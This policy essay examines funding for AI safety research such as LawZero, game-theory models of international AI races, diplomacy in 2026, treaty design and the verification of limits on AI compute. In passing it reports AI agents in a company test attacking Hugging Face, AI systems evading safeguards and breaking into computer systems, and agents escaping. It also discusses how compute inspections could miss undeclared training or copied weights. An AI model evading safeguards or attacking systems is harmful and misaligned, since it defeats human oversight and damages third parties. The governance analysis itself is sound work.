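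| Money for safety research | Announced | Approximate value in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | 20 million |
| LawZero, from private donors | by August 2025 | 35 million |
| Beckers's pledge | September 2026 | 55 to 60 million |
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | September 2026 | up to 210 million |

Together these come to about $320 million, most of it to be spent over several years. The five big American companies will probably spend $700 billion or more in 2026, over two thousand times as much. The comparison is unfair because most of the $700 billion pays for buildings and chips, and because the table omits other grants, the running costs of government institutes and the AI companies' own spending on safety, which may well be the largest item.

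It is fairer to compare spending on safety research with spending on AI research alone. If only a tenth of the $700 billion were for AI research, the one-third target would require those five companies to spend about $23 billion a year on safety, roughly seventy times the total in the table. To come close to the target, the companies would have to be spending tens of billions on safety internally.

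### LawZero's path from donors to governments

LawZero is the closest thing so far to one of Bengio's publicly funded laboratories. He began the work that led to it in the spring of 2024, and it developed inside Mila, his research institute. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes its origins. LawZero was incorporated in May 2025 and launched on 3 June, with more than 15 researchers working on Scientist AI.

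All of LawZero's early money was philanthropic. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put the initial backing at $30 million. The donors LawZero (2025) named at its launch included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, which is funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LawZero (2025) reported that a Gates Foundation grant in August brought the total to more than US$35 million.

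The first sign of public money came on 14 February 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference. The declaration mostly concerned computing, research, business and training. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) mentions LawZero's work only as "a potential area for future cooperation". Five days later, in New Delhi, Solomon said that his government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that LawZero could not say at that point how much money it wanted, though it planned to grow to more than 200 staff.

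By July it had about 40 people. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that he expected to have 100 within a year and eventually well over 300, and that he was asking Ottawa for money partly to pay for computing.

Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero on 16 September 2026 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had "secured" 300 million Canadian dollars, but LawZero's announcement (2026) describes funding of "up to CAD $300 million", so the final sum could be smaller. The money is for a larger international research team, a Berlin office and computers. Some of the computers will be in Canada, where LawZero is working with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C (Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*).

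C$300 million is six times what private donors had given by August 2025, at about 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, but far less than the billions that a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost. If LawZero employed 200 people at an average cost of C$250,000 each, salaries would come to C$50 million a year. Four years of salaries would leave C$100 million for everything else, including computers. That could pay for careful experiments on medium-sized models, but not for matching the leading companies.

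### What Canada and Germany get in return

The ten-country example makes it surprising that these two governments paid at all. If benefits are shared in proportion to GDP, Canada would receive about 2% of a worldwide benefit and Germany about 4%. For Canada to profit from safety alone, each dollar it spends would have to produce at least $50 of benefit worldwide. If the two countries split the bill in proportion to GDP, the threshold falls to about $17, which is a good reason to pay jointly. Both governments may expect returns that high, but their statements suggest another motive.

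BetaKit reported that Solomon called LawZero "homegrown innovation" that would strengthen Canada's control over its own AI and help build the next generation of AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". The February declaration was also about computing capacity, economic strength and less dependence on foreign technology. Canada gets a data centre project and keeps its most famous AI researcher, while Germany gets an office in Berlin. Neither country has to share these benefits, so a government can justify the spending to its own voters even if foreigners enjoy most of the extra safety.

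Local benefits can help anyone trying to fund a whole network, because each member could have its own laboratory and the jobs that come with it. If each dollar Canada spent on research returned $10 worldwide, Canada would get 20 cents, and another 80 cents in local benefits would cover the cost. The danger is that local benefits start to determine the research. A minister who has promised Canadian technology may favour a product that Canadian companies can sell over a safety method that LawZero gives away, although the free method would do far more for the weakest links.

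LawZero's plans could expose it to that pressure. According to its launch announcement, it was set up as a non-profit to insulate it "from market and government pressures", but its largest backers are now two governments. Its staff are also developing a product to sell. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the first aim was a tool that attaches to existing AI models, perhaps with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer, and that LawZero might one day offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT. Sales would make it less dependent on governments, but it would then rely more on customers.

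A funding agreement could help ensure that LawZero's work serves the public. The governments could leave scientific decisions to LawZero and promise the money for several years, so that a minister can't threaten to withdraw it over an unwelcome result. In return, LawZero could agree to publish its general safety methods and provide its guardrail free, or at cost, to developers who could not otherwise afford it.

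### Objections to public funding

One objection is that companies already have plenty of reason to make AI safe, because customers don't want dangerous products. This is partly true. Patriquin cites a market research forecast that sales of products for managing AI's risks will grow nearly 500%, to US$21 billion, by 2035. He also reports that large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses from AI, and that a KPMG researcher sees a widening "trust gap" that keeps businesses from using AI fully, so a company that could close that gap would make a lot of money.

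But customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. They will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent legal cases, but much less for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would mostly affect other people. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, hit a company that had no part in OpenAI's test.

A company's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. Suppose a company of that value has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but even if the accident bankrupted the company, its owners' expected loss would be only about $8.5 billion. The owners would gain from spending up to $8.5 billion to remove this danger, but the world should spend up to $100 billion. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the possible disaster gets larger.

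The argument shows that somebody should make up the difference, but it doesn't have to be the taxpayer. Governments could instead charge the companies that create the risk. A levy of 0.1% on $700 billion of annual spending would raise $700 million a year, more than three times the combined Canadian and German commitment. But the biggest companies are American, so a levy on them would need US agreement, while Canada and Germany could fund LawZero without anyone else's agreement.

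Another worry is that public money will replace private money. If donors only care that the research happens, a government grant gives them a reason to give elsewhere. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in a 2011 paper and found that each dollar of grants reduced private gifts by about 75 cents, mainly because the charities did less fundraising.

Public funding could displace only a small amount of LawZero's private funding at first, because its donors had given only about C$50 million. Even if LawZero lost that amount in donations, C$300 million in public money would leave it C$250 million better off. Public funding could also discourage larger gifts in future, but governments could guard against this by matching private donations instead of paying a fixed sum. The Alignment Project already combines public and private money. Displacement would be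 more serious inside AI companies, which might cut their own safety teams if public laboratories did the same work. Publicly funded researchers should therefore choose questions that companies neglect, and regulators should keep requiring companies to test their own products.

Bengio's concern that safety research can make AI more capable is also an objection to paying for it. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The technique later helped turn language models that only continued a text into ChatGPT, and the commercial race that followed was one of the things that alarmed Bengio.

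Safety research can also increase risk by making people trust AI more. Patriquin describes a RAND report from March 2026 which argues that investment in AI security could pay for itself, because reassured customers would adopt the technology faster. Faster adoption is good for ordinary products, but for systems that might cause a catastrophe, it can outweigh the safety gained in each one. For example, if a guardrail halves the risk from each system but leads companies to run three times as many, the total risk rises by half.

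These side effects are greater for some projects than for others, which is a reason to choose projects carefully. A test that detects whether an AI system is deceiving its users helps inspectors much more than it helps developers. Better security for the computers that store a model's weights doesn't make any AI more capable. A public funder can begin with these two kinds of work, which companies have less reason to pay for because they bring in few customers. It can also decide before the work starts who will judge whether to publish the results, because after a discovery the researchers and the minister who funded them will both want to announce it.

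## Why countries find it hard to agree

Funding safety research risks only a government's money, but slowing its own frontier AI development also risks letting a rival get ahead. A country may therefore be willing to pay its share of the research but refuse to slow its own development. How hard this problem is to solve depends largely on how dangerous governments believe AI to be.

### Temptation and trust

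In a simple model, two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Racing is better whatever the other state does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bengio told Wiblin that dilemmas of this kind lead companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

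Now add a shared danger. Whenever either state races, both lose 2, because a catastrophe caused by one would hurt them both.

| What the states do | Payoffs without the shared danger | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

If a state expects the other to hold back, it now does best by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2. If it expects the other to race, it does best by racing, since −1 is better than −2. Neither state wants to cheat a partner it trusts, so the remaining problem is whether they trust each other. This version of the game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

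How much trust the states need depends on the danger. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back, and d the loss that everyone suffers if anyone races. Apart from the danger, racing always gains a state 1. Holding back saves it d, but only if the other state holds back too, because otherwise the loss happens anyway. Restraint therefore pays when

p × d > 1.

If d is 2, a state will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If d is 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough. If d is less than 1, the state will race however much it trusts its rival. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) also uses game theory to look for a reason to cooperate. In the game above, the two states have such a reason only if both governments take the danger seriously and each knows that the other does. A government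 that puts d at 0.5 will race, and its rival will then have to race too, even if the rival puts d at 5.

In the game, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If instead one racer does everybody 2 units of harm and two racers do 4, because they make each other hurry, a state should hold back whatever its rival does. This is the best argument for a state to slow down alone, but it won't persuade a government that thinks it is more careful than its rival, because such a government will expect the world to be safer if it wins.

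States also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even without a shared danger. Suppose each state punishes cheating by racing in every later round. A state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, so restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But the threat of punishment won't deter a government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent lead, because that government doesn't expect another round.

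### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In both versions of the game, the players know exactly how much they will lose by racing. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when people are less sure. They put 400 students in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could hand in any number of them. Every chip handed in paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group handed in fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the players could suggest a target for the group and pledge an amount, but their pledges were not binding.

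Ten groups played by these rules. Another ten knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Ten more knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the last ten knew neither.

A large majority of groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Groups typically handed in fewer than 100 chips, which was too few wherever the threshold was. Players in these groups still suggested ambitious targets, but they pledged less than they had suggested and gave even less.

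If the group needs 150 chips to prevent disaster and everyone else gives 15, a player who gives only 14 saves 95 cents and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the trust problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

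The experiment's players were students who played once for a few euros, whereas governments have spies, allies and years of experience with each other. The experiment also had ten equal players, while the AI race has two leaders. But the same arithmetic applies to governments, and in one respect AI is a harder case. Barrett and Dannenberg told their players that there was a threshold and what range it lay in. Nobody can tell governments which AI system will be the first that people cannot control, and some governments doubt that there will be one.

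Governments could agree on a threshold of their own, such as the limit on training computation in the MAGIC proposal. This would give them something definite to coordinate on, but training a system 1% over the limit would not cause a catastrophe, so other countries would have to penalise any country that exceeded it. Better science would help more than an agreed limit. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered once the range of possible thresholds became narrow enough. Research that showed more precisely when AI becomes dangerous could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if it made no AI system safer.

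### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up the nine or so it had. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, beginning with the uranium mines. It would license and inspect the rest, and help countries to use atomic energy peacefully. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it.

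Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out a system of control afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to show foreign inspectors its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. If the system then broke down, the Americans would know how to build more and the Soviets might not. Gromyko's sequence would have required the United States to give up its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. Each side feared the −2 in the table, and either sequence would have exposed one of them to it.

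The quarrel over the veto was also about trust. The United States had many more friends at the UN than the Soviet Union did, so Soviet leaders expected to lose most votes in an authority that would control an important part of their economy. They also objected to its inspections as interference in their internal affairs. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's clause on punishment would only provoke them. Punishing a great power would mean war even if it had no veto.

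On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and he may have been determined to get the bomb on any terms. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about which order is best, but better evidence that great powers will refuse to hand over their most important laboratories, as MAGIC would require. Bengio's network would let countries keep their national programmes, but under his worldwide rules they would still have to agree whether inspection or restraint should come first.

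Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Baruch Plan partly supports this. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the strongest country in the world, proposed international ownership of its most powerful weapon, which would have been unthinkable before the war, but the plan was never adopted. Waiting for a crisis would also be a poor strategy for AI if people might be unable to stop the first real crisis.

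### Where governments stood in late 2026

National leaders and delegates mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026), but they disagreed about what to do.

Finland and Norway published a joint statement on 21 September, backed by leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The other countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The original list did not include the United Kingdom, France, India or Japan.

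*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is mainly a response to AI systems that have recently evaded safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems, and to warnings from leading scientists and executives that development may outpace people's ability to manage it. Its signatories want companies to test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. The word "explore" commits nobody to anything, which probably helped attract signatures.

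The American government has several reasons for rejecting international control of AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity. He called for "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country's independence depends on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. He said that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

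Trump also said that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". According to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), he had earlier dismissed the existential threat as a hoax and claimed that his administration already had tremendous power over AI companies. In the game's terms, he puts d close to zero. He also promised that the United States would win the contest (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*), so his government may not expect another round.

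**China.** China did not support the joint statement either, but it presents itself as a supporter of international rules. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China called for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Its reasons go back to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which it said that all countries, whatever their size or political system, had an equal right to develop AI. It objected to exclusive groups that hold other countries back and to measures that disrupt the supply of technology, which include American controls on the export of advanced chips.

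In November 2026 China's foreign ministry again called for cooperation and rejected political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). This position also suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and gives up little by supporting UN rules while none of them limit its companies. Its objection to exclusive groups would apply to Bengio's coalition of democracies.

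On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, justified the subject by saying that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

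Bengio told the meeting that no country could contain the risks alone. He asked for safety rules, a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). These requests are more modest than his proposal for laboratories. Countries could accept the common definition and the reporting system without giving up any AI.

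Three days before that meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent called the talks successful (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), though their diplomats had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

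By 27 September the US and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a communication channel and to discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. Six days later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

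The American position is less contradictory than it looks. An alert channel leaves every decision to Washington, whereas an international institution might not. But a government that saw no shared danger would have no use for alerts, so American officials apparently see somewhat more shared danger than Trump's speech suggests.

### Secret research and the order of steps

Countries guard their military research closely, and much of the most advanced AI research may soon be military or at least secret. To prove it was complying with a limit on AI, a government might have to let foreign inspectors into the data centres that also run its intelligence work. It might suspect the inspectors of spying, as the Soviet Union did.

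To make agreement easier, Bengio proposes that the United States and China agree on principles before anyone tries to write a global treaty. In his 2023 statement to the American advisory committee, he proposed that the principles include a process for revising safety standards as research advances. The two countries would then bring in the G7 and other important states, friendly or not, and finally the wider world through bodies such as the UN and the OECD. He still held broadly this view in July 2026, when he told GZERO Media (2026) that cooperation between the major AI powers, and ultimately among all countries, would be critical.

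One reason to start with two states is that, in the game, each added rival makes restraint riskier. If a state is 90% sure that its only rival will hold back, and d is 2, restraint is the better choice. With nine rivals, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only 39%, and restraint is no longer the better choice. Two governments could also begin with promises that would do them little harm if the other side cheated. For example, they could promise to alert each other if an AI agent escapes, which need not reveal how the agent works. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

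Countries have reached agreements before by leaving out issues they couldn't settle. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had argued for years about inspections to detect underground tests, so they left underground tests out of the ban. More than 100 countries later joined. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping similarly agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But governments may stop at the easy part. The 1963 treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and the arms race continued.

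An agreement between two rivals could also leave other countries with rules they had no part in writing. The United States and China could reduce this problem by making promises only about their own behaviour, such as issuing alerts and not launching AI attacks against each other, and leaving rules for other countries to a wider negotiation.

### Commercial interests and a coalition without the great powers

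Governments want the jobs, tax revenue and military advantages that come with a leading AI industry. Some hope to attract companies by regulating less than their neighbours. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised the General Assembly not to regulate AI in advance, to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents and to offer them tax incentives. If enough countries compete this way, companies may respond to strict rules by moving their riskiest work to another country rather than stopping it.

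Companies in the AI industry have different interests. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, thought the fears were overblown. The division makes commercial sense, because a developer can accept a limit that binds its rivals equally, just as a state can, but a chip supplier loses sales if all developers slow down. Large developers may also benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Security Council about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also has a commercial interest, because his company depends on openly shared models.

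A coalition that starts without the great powers could use access to its members' markets to hold AI companies to account without American consent. If the 20 signatories of the joint statement all required the same independent tests, a company would have to pass them to sell its AI in Germany, Canada or Singapore, wherever it had trained the system. Companies might prefer one common test to 20 different ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that makers of AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

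But rules about sales don't cover what happens before a product goes on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test inside OpenAI, and a company could keep its most dangerous system for its own research. The United States might also retaliate against countries that exclude American products.

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, shows what such a coalition can achieve and where it is weak. Canada and other supportive countries negotiated it without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty made landmines disreputable, and the United States largely stopped using them for many years without joining. However, in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined. Members of an AI coalition might also leave if a great power outside it gained a frightening lead.

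It is also unclear who would lead the coalition. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But his AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested on 23 September that Canada was not taking a leading role.

### What poorer countries want in return

A country with no frontier AI may see little reason to accept inspections over a danger that comes from companies in California or Hangzhou. But other countries need its cooperation, since a company or criminal group could move there to escape the rules. *Benefit sharing* means giving such countries part of the gains from AI in return for joining.

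Suppose that joining costs a country 5 in inspections and abandoned projects, and gives it extra safety worth only 1. It will refuse unless the others pay it at least 4. If its membership is worth 20 to the others, any payment between 4 and 20 leaves both sides better off. The others still have to decide who pays, and the country has an incentive to exaggerate its costs.

Governments asked for quite different things in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements.

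| Country | What its representative said |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Barbados | Every state should have a chance to shape the rules |
| DR Congo | It supports a fund to build poorer countries' capacity |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | Fear should not decide its technological future |
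| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" |
| South Africa | Africa must help to write the rules |

Some of these requests are easier to meet than others. Rich countries would have to pay for a fund, and they would lose some control by giving others seats in a negotiation, but neither concession makes AI more dangerous. India's demand is harder to satisfy because access to somebody else's model is not the same as having its own, and the owner could cut off access during a dispute. A limit that applied only to the most powerful systems would leave India free to build most of what it needs today, though it might still resent the limit later if its own companies caught up.

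The gatekeeping that Pakistan warned about is a serious problem for Bengio's design, because the coalition would develop very powerful AI in secret in its own laboratories while asking everyone else to show restraint. Sharing the benefits would compensate outsiders for this inequality but would not remove it.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa also mentioned their minerals, which suggests that they think they have something to bargain with. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but a threat to withhold it would be weaker than that share implies, because most cobalt goes into batteries and a shortage would not quickly stop AI chip production.

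The best precedent for paying countries to join is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India at first stayed out because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country eventually became a member. The protocol also gave countries another reason to join by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with non-members.

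An AI agreement would be harder to arrange in this way because a general-purpose AI system, unlike a better refrigerator, can be a weapon. Members could safely share a vaccine that AI had designed, or the use of a monitored model for medical diagnosis, but not the weights of their most capable system. Countries that remember broken promises will also want some of the benefits before they accept the limits, so a fund that began paying when they signed would be more convincing than a share of future profits.

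### Legal routes

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, who was legal adviser to the US State Department under Barack Obama, has helped to develop a method that doesn't need a new treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which published several statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, including those against hospitals and elections. More than 100 international lawyers signed each statement. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group also plans to address AI.

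International law already forbids a state from knowingly allowing others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for explosions that damaged British warships because Albania must have known about the mines in its waters and had given no warning. A lawyer could argue that the duty applies to a government that knows an AI company on its territory is running agents that break into foreign computers.

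The argument is weak because the word "knowingly" limits it to dangers a government knew about. Australia could hardly have used it over the breach of its Medicare portal unless the American government knew of the danger in time. If companies had to report dangers promptly, governments would know of more of them and so bear more legal responsibility, which might make some governments reluctant to require such reporting.

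Countries that want a more authoritative answer could ask the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu led a campaign that produced such an opinion on climate change in July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the United States might ignore one on AI. But they can influence national courts, and they let small countries raise questions that the great powers would rather avoid.

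Inspections, shared funds and a permanent staff would need a treaty. An article on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog compares four kinds of AI organisation and favours one run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. The organisation's tasks would include transferring technology and preventing a dangerous concentration of AI.

The treaty's drafters will have to decide how many countries, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect. The Ottawa Treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries and came into force in 1999, about 15 months after it opened for signature. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 particular countries, including the United States and China, and is still not in force. Accepting any 40 countries allows a coalition to start without the great powers. Requiring particular countries protects each member from binding itself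 while a rival remains free, which is what the states in the trust game fear, but it lets any one of those countries delay the treaty for all the others.

An AI treaty could use both rules. Incident reporting, common tests and the fund for poorer countries could begin after 20 ratifications, while limits on frontier AI would take effect only once the United States and China had both ratified them. Either country could then accept the limits without being bound by them before the other.

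## How compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China is likely to ratify limits on frontier AI unless it can check whether the other is keeping them. Such checking is called *verification*. Bengio's plan needs it for members' promise not to use the laboratories' discoveries to dominate anyone, and for every country's promise that nobody on its territory will secretly train a dangerous AI system.

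The promise not to train AI systems in secret resembles a promise not to build nuclear weapons, because breaking either one takes equipment that is scarce, expensive and hard to hide. Training a frontier system takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can therefore look for secret training by counting chips and measuring electricity use.

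The promise about domination would be harder to check than a limit on uranium enrichment. Uranium enriched to 90% has few peaceful uses, so a state that makes it invites suspicion. But searching a power grid's software for weaknesses takes the same computation whether the aim is repair or attack. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) concede in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no device attached to the chips could distinguish the two. Technology could at most check narrower promises, for example that a model runs only in named civilian data centres. Even that check would miss a list of software flaws that someone took out on a memory stick. Checking the ban on domination would therefore depend mainly on people, such as laboratory staff willing to report a breach.

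### What nuclear inspectors do

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept *safeguards* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Operators then keep accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. Inspectors visit to measure what is there, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. If they find only 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is about as much as the IAEA thinks a bomb might take. When a state can't or won't explain what inspectors have found, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

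For AI, a government would declare its advanced chips by serial number, the data centres that house them and any large training run it planned. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also proposes registering chip factories and their most important machines, and inspecting all of these at random.

Accounting is harder. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but inspectors would also have to account for what the chips had computed. Nvidia's H100 chip can manage roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so a data centre with 10,000 of them can perform about 10²⁵ in a month. If the operator can show what 90% of these were for, the remaining 10% is still 10²⁴, the most that the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would allow for a whole training run. Large plutonium plants have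 the same problem, because a small percentage error in measurement can amount to enough plutonium for a bomb.

Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all this traffic. On-site inspection is usable now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

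The parallel with nuclear inspections no longer holds once a model is finished, because anyone with access to its weights can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors could test the model a company showed them, but they couldn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

Referral to the Security Council would also be weaker under an AI treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and all five can veto action by the Council. An AI treaty would have to cover two of those powers, the United States and China, before anyone else. If inspectors caught either one cheating, the most realistic penalty would be for the other to stop complying. The United States did this in 2019, when it accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles and withdrew.

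The IAEA's worst failure was missing Iraq's secret enrichment programme, which it discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme ran at undeclared sites while Iraq's declared material passed inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two tasks, checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no computing is undeclared. Most of the sophisticated technology helps with the first task.

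### Chips that keep their own records

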